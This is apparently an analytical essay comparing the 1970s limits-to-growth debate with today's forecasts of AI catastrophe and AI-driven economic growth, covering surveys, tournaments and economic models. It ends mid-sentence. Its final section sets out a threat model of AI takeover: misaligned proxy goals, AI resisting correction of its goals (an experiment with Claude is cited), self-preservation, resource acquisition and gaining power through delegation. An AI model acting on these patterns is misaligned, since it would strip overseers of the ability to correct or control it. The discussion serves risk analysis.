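The Club of Rome softened its position early. Gordon gathered from press reports and summaries of its April 1976 meeting in Philadelphia that its members no longer believed in insurmountable physical limits. They had turned their attention to the gap between rich and poor countries and the kinds of growth the environment could bear.

The MIT team changed less. Nordhaus examined the program behind *Beyond the Limits* and counted seven changes since 1972. Industry now needed fewer resources per unit of output, for example, factories could invest in pollution control, and parents wanted fewer children. All of these reflected what had happened since the first model. But most of the equations were the same, technology still didn't improve continuously, and the model still collapsed. The team had updated its numbers but kept the model's structure, which is what we would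 expect if structure is the part of a disciplinary prior that evidence is least likely to change.

Nordhaus called his paper "Lethal Model 2" because he thought the sequel had the same plot as the original. But he conceded that critics would have been wrong to claim that the pessimistic scenario could never occur, and that a price system can signal absolute scarcity but can't prevent it. In his simple version of the model, living standards keep rising if technology improves by more than about 0.25% a year, compared with a historical rate of 1% to 2% in rich countries. He regarded the dispute as a question of measurement that neither side's theory could settle.

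He then tried to measure it. He compared an economy with realistic limits to an imaginary one that could have as much fuel, ore, land and clean air as it wanted at current prices, and estimated how far apart they would be by 2050:

| Limit | Output lost by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3% |
| Land | 3.6% |
| Local pollution | 3.0% |
| Other minerals | 2.0% |
| Greenhouse warming | 2.0% |

These add up to about a fifth of output. With the limits, people in rich countries would be about two and a half times as well off in 2050 as in 1980, rather than three times. Nordhaus described the figures as extremely tentative and said they left out tropical deforestation, plagues and other dangers. Martin Weitzman, commenting on the paper, thought that spending on pollution control understated the cost of environmental damage, but not by enough to overturn the conclusion.

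Nordhaus also reported that the prices of most minerals had fallen relative to wages for about a century, but that for many of them the fall stopped around 1970, just as the debate was starting. This should have made economists more cautious, though he did not think it amounted to a major turn toward scarcity, since most prices had fallen again in the 1980s. At the start of the paper he warned that earlier false cries of wolf do "not mean that the woods are safe." The failed famine forecasts are a reason to trust Ehrlich less about famine, but they provide little evidence about the climate.

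Stavins even described a case in which overshoot and collapse made sense to an economist. Some animals need a minimum population to find mates and survive predators. If hunters push them below it, their numbers keep falling even after the hunting stops. Hunters drove the passenger pigeon to extinction without having to shoot every bird. Stavins also observed that "exhaustible" resources such as copper had turned out to be hard to exhaust because someone owns them and charges for them. He thought renewable resources such as fisheries and forests were in more danger because often nobody does.

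By 1992, the two sides had moved closer on one point. The modelers had shifted their emphasis from running out of minerals to pollution and the overuse of living resources, and leading economists agreed that markets would not automatically protect those resources. The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the sequel in *Five Tools for Going Forward*, thought that substitution after the 1973 oil crisis had been strikingly easy, but that many of the first book's environmental concerns had become respectable. The two sides still disagreed about whether the likely result was a modest loss of income or a collapse.

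Some people hardly changed their views. Solow later recalled thinking that the message of *The Limits to Growth* was "mostly hot air" and said he had not changed his mind, although he came to think that resource-intensive growth in China and India might have altered the situation. Ehrlich kept warning of collapse. After he died, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute calling him a visionary. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that his vision had included pressing India to sterilize men by force.

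### Economists and ecologists write together

In 1995 the economist Kenneth Arrow and ten colleagues, including the ecologists C. S. Holling and Simon Levin, published *Economic Growth, Carrying Capacity, and the Environment*. Some economists had been arguing that pollution rises as a poor country industrializes and then falls as it grows rich. Arrow and his colleagues accepted that this had happened with some pollutants, mostly those that do quick, local harm. They saw no such pattern for carbon dioxide or for stocks of natural resources, and concluded that growth was no substitute for environmental policy. They also wrote that the earth's carrying capacity is not fixed and depends on technology and on what people want, a point economists had been making to the modelers since 1972.

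Ehrlich joined Arrow, Dasgupta, Heal and others in writing *Are We Consuming Too Much?* (2004). They proposed adding up everything a society can use to support itself in the future, including machines, skills, forests and minerals, and checking whether the total per person is falling. They found that it was falling in some poor regions, including sub-Saharan Africa. People there were using up natural resources faster than they were building other kinds of wealth.

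This is the most striking change of position in the dispute. Under the measure, schools and factories can make up for lost forests, which is the kind of substitution economists had always defended. The economists, in turn, signed a paper that took overconsumption seriously and found some of it. The two sides agreed on a method before looking at the numbers, much as Keyfitz had recommended. But scholars who agree to write with their opponents are probably more flexible than most, so the papers show only that some people from both fields could find common ground.

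### The 2026 revival

In June 2026 the growth debate returned to the newspapers, with well-known economists arguing for limits. In *We Economists have done the Maths*, De Schutter, Stiglitz and colleagues called growth a "doomed strategy" and said it was dangerous for an economy to depend on endless expansion. Thomas Piketty, known for his work on inequality, was a co-author. The same month his research group published its *Global Justice Report*, which proposed limiting growth per person in Western countries to between 0% and 0.5% a year. In *Rethinking prosperity within planetary boundaries*, Piketty (2026) argues that even a massive shift to renewable energy would not keep warming below 2°C unless people also worked shorter hours, changed their diets and used fewer materials.

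Stiglitz's signature stands out because in 1974 he showed how technical progress could sustain consumption on a finite resource. He hasn't necessarily contradicted himself. The 2026 article doesn't predict that minerals will run out. It criticizes growth for failing to end poverty and for destabilizing the climate, and his 1974 model included neither problem. The article also says that many poor countries still need to grow.

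Other economists disagree. Philippe Aghion and Simon Johnson, Nobel laureates like Stiglitz, have argued that Europe's relative decline comes from too little innovation. In *The shrinking arguments for slowing growth* (2026), the columnist John Burn-Murdoch grants that high inequality can be harmful but points to the close link between rising incomes and falling poverty.

We can therefore no longer tell which side someone is on from their field, at least among the most prominent economists. The divide looks more political than it did to Norgaard in 1989. Both sides now accept that the climate is a serious problem, but they differ over inequality, redistribution and how far governments should direct the economy. However, these few famous economists may not represent the profession. According to eoinaldo, mainstream economists have paid little attention to research on degrowth, the deliberate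 shrinking of production in rich countries, and believe they won the argument over *The Limits to Growth* long ago.

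## How far apart forecasters are on AI catastrophe

People can now check many forecasts from the growth debate against what happened. Forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 won't come due for decades, and no one would survive to check a correct prediction of extinction. Researchers have therefore asked different groups the same questions and compared their answers. They have found a large gap between the forecasts of superforecasters and AI specialists, but they have collected little data on what economists think about extinction.

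### The 2022 tournament

About half of the 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were superforecasters, and the rest were domain experts. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they went through four stages over four months. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments, and everyone had a last chance to revise their forecasts. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

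They could score a question about 2024 by waiting for the outcome. For 2050 and 2100 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's answers. For example, a superforecaster might think the chance of AI extinction is 0.1% but expect the median expert to say 4%. The superforecaster writes down both numbers and earns more if the second is close to the experts' actual median.

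Scoring forecasters on how well they predict others' answers gives them a reason to understand people who disagree with them, but it measures their knowledge of opinion rather than of AI. A whole group could score well by sharing the same mistake. People who are good at predicting others' answers tend to be better at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether that holds for events several decades away.

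Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the results for AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives those for all dangers combined:

| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

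The expert column includes only AI specialists for the AI questions. For the other two questions, it includes experts on all the dangers in the tournament, such as nuclear weapons and disease.

The specialists' median probability of human extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for an AI catastrophe was five to six times as high. Months of argument did little to narrow these gaps. Both groups thought humanity would probably survive the century, but even the superforecasters' median for extinction was about 1 in 260, a risk few people would accept from any other product.

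The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about dangers in general, but that can't explain all of their disagreement over AI. They put the probability of catastrophe from any cause only about twice as high as the superforecasters did, and the gap on AI was much wider.

The medians also don't show how much individuals differed. Seven participants put the chance of AI extinction at exactly zero. Among the others, one in twenty put it at 37% or more.

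Not all generalists give low numbers, either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. That is close to the specialists' median in the tournament, although most Metaculus users are not AI specialists. A few very high forecasts can raise an average, so the typical user's forecast may be closer to the superforecasters' than the average is.

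### Who the tournament's AI experts were

"AI researchers" is too broad a label for the tournament's AI experts, who numbered only about 30. The organizers approached groups working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and also advertised online, then picked the applicants who seemed to know the most. This is a sensible way to find well-informed people, but it can bring in specialists in AI policy or existential risk who have never built an AI system, and it leaves out researchers who don't want to spend a summer thinking about human extinction.

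Many of the domain experts also had ties to effective altruism, which makes the problem worse. The tournament's 3% and 12% are median forecasts from about 30 knowledgeable volunteers and don't measure what the AI research profession believes. Replacing a few of the volunteers could have changed both figures noticeably.

### What AI researchers answer

For the profession there is a much larger survey. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked people who had published in six leading outlets for AI research about the future of their field, and 2,778 replied. The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions, chosen at random:

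| What causes the outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Researchers asked about disaster from losing control of AI gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about disaster from AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way such a disaster could happen. Adding a 100-year deadline should have lowered the answers, but the median stayed at 5%. The respondents seem to have been giving rough impressions, and a difference of a few percentage points between two groups of forecasters could easily come from the wording of the question.

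The same thing happened with a question about when machines would outperform people at every task. The 50% point was 34 years away when respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, but 17 years away when they gave dates for fixed probabilities.

The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. Depending on the version of the question, between 41% and 51% put the risk at 10% or more. But in a separate question, 68% thought good long-run outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones.

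The researchers' 5% is higher than the 3% from the tournament's specialists, but the survey's question was broader. It included a future in which people survive but permanently lose power over their lives, and two of its versions had no deadline. Given these differences, the two groups' estimates are roughly consistent, which is some evidence that the specialists' numbers were not due only to who had volunteered.

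Critics have raised the same suspicion about the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to its framing and its connections with effective altruism. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the group that ran the survey, replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. But 15% of those invited took part, so worried researchers could still have signed up more often than others.

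AI Impacts has a better argument. It asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only about 10% described the subject as a particular interest. Those who had thought about it a little or very little also gave a median of 5%, so the result did not come from a high turnout among people already worried about AI.

But if people who barely remember considering the question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. The 2023 survey is therefore good evidence that most AI researchers do not dismiss the danger, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

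AI researchers may have become more worried since 2023, but two surveys about the pace of AI used questions too different to measure a trend. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic for humanity, and about 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. People can also want AI to slow down because of jobs or misinformation, so support for a slowdown can't be used as an estimate of extinction risk.

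### The panel's risk survey of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel returns to the same people every month, and between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them about AI catastrophe. It used two scenarios for the state of AI in 2030. If progress is slow, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians for the experts:

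| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who held these views and was unsure about the pace would give an overall probability between 2% and 10% for 2100. The tournament's specialists had said 12%, with no condition about pace. The newer group of experts is different and includes economists, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried since 2022.

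The panel doesn't yet allow a comparison of economists with AI experts, because the institute's summary gives only one catastrophe median for all the experts together. It gives no median for superforecasters, so there is no newer version of the tournament's main comparison either.

It does compare experts and superforecasters on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the general public said 35%. Superforecasters evidently don't think AI is safe, but in 2022 they doubted that it would kill hundreds of millions of people. One reason some panelists gave for similar doubts was that a smaller disaster would push governments to act first.

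The panel's experts also gave a median 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI in that case, compared with about 30% if progress is slow.

Another 2026 study shows how much forecasts depend on how large a disaster must be to count as a catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists using the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's views in between. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that these experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The panel's experts put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less. The two groups may not disagree,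 though, because the Delphi study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic, while the panel required about 800 million deaths.

The wording of the scenario questions has also caused trouble. In an early survey, the institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the best match for 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. The two differ, since someone certain that 30% of the panel will pick "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they see no chance of it being the most popular choice. The institute corrected its report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out.

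### Growth forecasts by group

The best evidence on economists' views comes from a study that asked about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 were policy researchers.

The team invited 4,866 economists and AI experts to take a survey that lasted about eight hours, and 147 finished it. Only two of the 69 economists who took part came from the study's list of well-known names, which included Nobel laureates. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. This corrects for age and geography, but not for other differences between economists who would spend eight hours on questions about AI and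 those who wouldn't.

Participants judged how likely AI progress by 2030 was to be slow, moderate or rapid. The slow scenario is fairly demanding. In it, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical work. They then forecast yearly growth in the American economy, both overall and in each scenario:

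| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth in 2045–49 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI experts had nearly the same expectations about the pace of AI, and both forecast 2.5% growth for 2025–29. They disagreed mainly about the effect of rapid progress by mid-century, when AI experts expected growth about one and a half times as fast as economists did. Even the AI experts' forecasts were far below the 30% a year that some writers on AI consider possible.

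Forecasts varied more within each group than between groups. Assuming rapid progress, the groups' median forecasts for growth in 2025–29 ranged from 3.3% to 3.7%, while the middle half of economists' forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%. The groups' average estimates of the chance of slow progress ranged from 38% to 45%, while the middle half of AI experts' estimates ranged from 17% to 60%.

### Pace or effects

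Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who compiled published estimates in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), thinks the first is the main reason. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he writes, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

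Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out a set of numbers is. The researchers pooled all the forecasts and split the total variance into four parts, two for disagreement between people and two for each person's own uncertainty.

A simplified case with four economists shows how it works. Two put the chance of rapid progress at 10%, and two at 20%. In each pair, one economist expects growth of 2% normally and 3% if progress is rapid, and the other expects 3% and 4%. Each economist's growth forecast has a standard deviation of one percentage point in either scenario.

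**Uncertainty about growth.** The standard deviation is 1, so the variance is 1² = 1.

**Disagreement about growth.** In each scenario, the forecasts lie half a point above or below their average. That adds 0.5² = 0.25.

Rapid progress would add one point of growth, but nobody knows whether it will happen. The variance in growth from this uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a person who gives rapid progress a 10% chance and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for one who gives it a 20% chance. The average of the two variances is 0.125.

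**Disagreement about pace.** The economists' probabilities lie 0.05 above or below their average of 0.15. Multiplying this 0.05 difference by the one point of growth at stake and squaring the result gives 0.0025.

The total is 1.3775. The shares are close to what Karger and colleagues found for the real economists:

| Source of variation | Share in the example | Share in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 |
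|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 73% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 18% | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty about pace | 9% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about pace | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from individual economists' stated uncertainty. Nearly all of the disagreement between economists is about what AI would do to the economy. This pattern is stronger in forecasts of how many adults will be working or looking for work in 2050, where disagreement about AI's effects makes up 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about AI's pace only 0.2%.

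The analysis may understate how much pace matters, because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios and so counts disagreement over which of those will happen as disagreement about effects. A rough calculation from the economists' published answers suggests that correcting this would raise the share attributed to pace from 0.3% to about 2%, which is still small. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may picture different AI systems when they read the description of rapid progress, in which case some of the apparent disagreement about the economy is really about AI. They judged this effect to be limited, based on the participants' written explanations.

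The result also depends on how much growth people expect rapid progress to add. In the example, it adds one percentage point. If all four economists thought it would add 20 points, the same disagreement about pace would contribute 0.05² × 20² = 1 to the variance, four times as much as their disagreement about growth. Cunningham's comparison included forecasts from the AI industry that were much higher than those in the survey. People who agree that very capable AI would transform the economy disagree mainly about when it will arrive. Karger and colleagues surveyed people who mostly don't believe it would, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. But the survey does refute the idea that economists expect modest growth only because they expect AI's capabilities to be limited.

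### Do economists side with the superforecasters?

The comparison with the 1970s puts economists with superforecasters on the side that considers extinction less likely. This grouping is about right for economic growth, since the two groups gave the same overall forecasts, but nobody has published the numbers that would show it is right for extinction.

The 2022 tournament compared superforecasters with specialists in particular dangers, and its headline results don't list economists separately. The 2026 panel asked economists about AI catastrophe but reported their answers together with everyone else's. Karger and colleagues report no extinction forecasts, but they write in their summary of the study that some economists, when explaining their growth forecasts, mentioned existential risk from AI as one of several unlikely events that could make those forecasts wrong.

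Economists have also written about extinction without forecasting it. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much extinction risk a well-meaning planner should accept for faster growth. Its probabilities are illustrations, and it includes a warning not to attribute them to the experts whose views inspired the scenarios. The paper can therefore show how an economist would weigh the danger, but it isn't evidence of how likely economists think extinction is.

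That leaves inferring economists' views of the risk from their growth forecasts. Median forecasts are weak evidence because they describe the middle of what a person expects, and extinction lies at the far end. An economist could expect growth of 2.5% and also believe there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone. The lower end of the forecasts is more informative. If progress is rapid, the median economist saw a 10% chance of growth below 1% in 2045–49. Someone who thought it 20% likely that AI would have wrecked the economy by then should have given a growth rate much lower than 1%, assuming they had such a disaster in mind when they answered. So the typical economist in the study probably puts the risk by 2050 below about 10%, even with rapid progress. The panel's experts put it at 5%, so this upper limit doesn't show whether economists differ from the people they supposedly disagree with.

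The AI experts' answers are another reason not to infer low extinction estimates from modest growth forecasts. The experts expected growth of only 3% a year in the late 2040s, so the same inference would mean they also gave low extinction estimates. Yet people who work on AI are supposed to be the ones worried about extinction.

How fast economists expect AI to progress doesn't place them in either camp. Suppose an economist and a superforecaster both accept the panel's median risks of AI catastrophe by 2100, 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and both put the risk at 5% with moderate progress. If each weights these risks by their own group's average probabilities for the three scenarios, the economist's overall estimate is about 4.5% and the superforecaster's about 4.3%. Any large difference between them would have to come from how dangerous they think capable AI is, which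 growth forecasts don't measure.

Economists may still turn out to give relatively low probabilities of catastrophe. Many of them expect technology to spread slowly and institutions to adapt, and they might well reason about catastrophe the same way they reason about growth. But the panel's earlier surveys found few differences between economists and computer scientists on how AI would develop and spread. The institute already has the economists' answers to its catastrophe question and could settle much of this by publishing them separately.

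## How economists and AI researchers reason about advanced AI

Most economists who study AI and growth start by dividing work into tasks. Bringing a new drug to patients takes thousands of them, from designing molecules to running trials and persuading regulators. AI may do some of these tasks at almost no cost, but as long as people have to do the rest, their speed limits how fast the drug reaches patients. Researchers who expect explosive growth ask what happens once machines can do every task, including those in research. Specialists make a separate argument for extinction risk.

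### Tasks and bottlenecks

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, makes the simplest calculation, using Hulten's theorem. If AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly the share of tasks affected, measured by cost, times the average saving. For example, if AI makes 5% of all work 15% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.75%, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year over a decade. Acemoglu's own estimate was about 0.07 points a year. Karger and colleagues report that Aghion and Bunel, who made different assumptions about adoption and about which tasks AI can profitably do, estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points a year.

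The theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it can't show what would happen if AI took over half of all work. For that, economists use the constant-elasticity formula that Solow's generation applied to natural resources. Give equal weight to automated work (A) and the work people still do (H), and start both at 1:

**Y = [0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5 × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity**

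If AI multiplies automated work by 100 while human work stays the same, the output depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, the bracket is 0.505, and output is 1 divided by 0.505, or 1.98. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, the bracket is 5.5, and output is 5.5 squared, or about 30.

| Automated work | Output at elasticity 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
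| 100 times | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 1.35 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

When the elasticity is well below 1, most of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement, and after that only more human work can raise output much. Economists call the human tasks weak links. They often illustrate the idea with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although almost everything else worked.

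Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, connect this to an older observation by William Baumol. Farms and factories have improved greatly, and partly for that reason they now make up a smaller share of the economy, while services that improve slowly make up a larger one. Growth may therefore depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They also note that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research.

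### How slowly the weak links give way

Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most detailed attempt to quantify this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. They also estimate that if American businesses had automated no tasks beyond those machines already did in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have occurred. They measured how many tasks businesses had automated by querying ChatGPT's research tool, an approach they call a "heroic measurement".

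Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit because such firms can also change which tasks they automate. At 0.3, an AI with unlimited productivity at everything software now does would raise output by less than 2%. Unlimited productivity at all cognitive work, which they count as a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18% at that elasticity, but would more than triple it at an elasticity of 0.75.

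Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation spreads and also speeds up research. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060. However, if some essential tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, even if they are a small part of the economy. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5% a year.

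### When machines can do everything

The case for explosive growth does not assume that human work stays scarce. If AI multiplies both halves of the economy in the worked example by 100, output rises a hundredfold whatever the elasticity, which matters only while some tasks still need people.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner explain why full automation would be different. A company that wants twice as many engineers has to find and train them. If AI can do their work, the company can buy twice as many chips instead. Output can then grow about as fast as the world's computing power, which they say grows 20–30% a year. They assume that energy and other hardware keep up.

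Research could add a reinforcing loop, in which more output pays for more research, the research improves the machines, and the better machines produce more output. According to Karger and colleagues, a review by Trammell and Korinek found that growth in such models can keep accelerating if AI automates both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor. They acknowledge that regulation, physical limits or difficulty controlling the AI could prevent that growth.

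In Jones and Tonetti's equations, the loop runs away if each round adds more to output than the last. Suppose output rises by 1% and research spending rises with it. In a version of their first simulation where the share of tasks needing people shrinks toward zero, the extra research eventually adds another 0.95% to output. Each round is a little smaller than the one before, so growth settles down. With the computer industry's numbers, the extra research adds 2.06%, so each round is about twice as large as the one before.

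In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the model leaves out what is new about AI. It has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that mainly improves AI. It spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. It also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In the fastest scenario of a later version of Jones and Tonetti's work, growth reaches 13% by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

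Nordhaus, who had criticized Forrester's world model in 1973, looked for early signs of explosive economic growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He concluded that the key question was how easily information could replace other inputs. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, one of his simulations set the elasticity of substitution between them at 1.25 and let capital improve by 10% a year. Growth then accelerates even though the pace of invention never changes. If this were happening, productivity growth should be speeding up and owners of capital should be taking a rising share of income. Four of Nordhaus's six predictions failed, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. But his data came from before today's AI systems, so they are better evidence about ordinary computers than about AI.

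### Easy substitution then, hard substitution now

In the 1970s economists were calm about resource limits because they expected substitution to be easy, whereas many are now calm about AI because they expect it to be hard. This assumption greatly affects the predicted loss of output. In Solow's model, cutting resource use by 90% reduces output by 21% if the elasticity of substitution between capital and resources is 1, the value he favored, and by 74% if it is 0.3.

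A critic could say that economists expect the future to resemble the past and pick whichever elasticity gives that result. An economist could reply that copper and computing are different inputs and need not be equally easy to replace.

Some evidence supports the economist's reply. Stiglitz's test of income shares had suggested that land was easy to replace. Jones and Tonetti apply the same test to computing power, which has become abundant. If substitution is hard, an abundant input's share of income should fall. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, and its share has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. The test gave opposite results for land and computing power, so economists did not simply choose the elasticity they needed.

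We can't learn much about the extreme case from either answer, however. Stiglitz had data from an economy with plenty of resources, and Jones and Tonetti have data from one in which computers could not do most jobs. Jones and Tonetti also tried three assumptions about the distant future: people always have to do some tasks, machines eventually do everything, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. With the numbers for American business as a whole, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. We therefore can't tell from past growth which assumption is right, just as people in 1972 couldn't tell from past growth whether it had a distant limit.

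A prior expectation that past trends will continue has the most influence here, where data are lacking. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that computing became about 100 million times cheaper over half a century while American growth stayed near 2%. This argument is reasonable for a technology that helps people with their work, but much weaker for one that might replace them. Kling (2026), in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, calls Jones's view "a fairly standard economist's take".

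In the growth survey, economists expect that if AI surpasses people at most work by 2030, growth will be 3.5% in the late 2040s, one percentage point above their overall forecast. An extra point a year for 20 years would make the economy 22% larger. At an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited productivity in only 37% of the economy would be enough to produce that gain. Weak links alone can't explain why the economists expect such a small effect from AI that can do most work. They must also expect slow or incomplete adoption, as many of them said.

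So both explanations are partly right. Economists have separate evidence for the two elasticities, but in each dispute many of them went beyond that evidence and made an assumption that favored continuity. Training in economics doesn't require that assumption. Anton Korinek, one of the main writers on explosive growth, is an economist, and in one of his models productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

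### The argument for extinction

Even a perfect growth forecast would not give the odds of extinction. In most growth models, machines have a level of productivity but no aims, their owners decide what they do, and nothing they do can kill the population. Because these models rule out extinction from the start, they can't provide evidence that it is unlikely. Solow complained that the doomsday models had assumed their conclusion. Anyone who cites a standard growth model as a reason not to fear AI also assumes the conclusion, in this case that AI won't cause extinction.

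Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its harms, because someone who breaks a single link can do enormous damage. An AI that was superhuman only at programming could help a criminal attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The specialists' main argument concerns AI that acts on its own goals. Growiec and Prettner set out a version of it for economists. It has four premises, and a skeptic can challenge each one.

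Developers may build AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Software can improve its own successors, and anyone with enough hardware can run more copies of it, whereas human experts can't be copied. The main objection is that intelligence isn't the only constraint. Experiments take time, and it takes years to build factories and expand the supply of chips and electricity. This is a good reason to expect slower progress, but not to expect progress to stop at the human level.

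The next premise is that the AI's goals will differ from ours. High intelligence can serve almost any goal, and nobody can write down exactly what people value, so developers have to train AI on imperfect substitutes. Growiec and Prettner imagine an AI that maximizes a measure of human consumption that leaves out fresh water. The AI would cut the water supply to the minimum, because supplying water uses resources without raising the measure. Many different goals would also give an AI reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources. A skeptic can answer that this describes a single-minded maximizer, while real systems learn from huge amounts of human writing and feedback and may pick up ordinary human limits on pursuing a goal. That makes the water example less likely, but the limits may not hold in situations unlike those in training.

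People would also have to fail to correct the AI's goals. An AI pursuing a goal has a reason to resist any change to that goal. Growiec and Prettner cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) observed this resistance in Anthropic's Claude. They also argue that people get only one chance, because an AI that has taken control won't let them try again. One objection is that developers can find and fix these faults in weaker systems first. How much this helps depends on whether an AI that can't yet take control behaves like one that can.

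Finally, the AI would need enough power to prevail, which it might gain without a fight. Companies that leave decisions to a faster machine could outcompete those that wait for a manager's approval, and armies face even stronger pressure to delegate. The usual objection is that many AI systems, owned by rivals, would keep one another in check. Growiec and Prettner think that one system would probably pull ahead, and that people might do badly even if none did. Another objection, based on weak links, is that killing people would defeat the AI's purposes as long as they perform tasks it can't do without. But this protection disappears with full automation, and it wouldn't stop an AI that miscalculates.

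Growiec and Prettner combine the steps into a formula:

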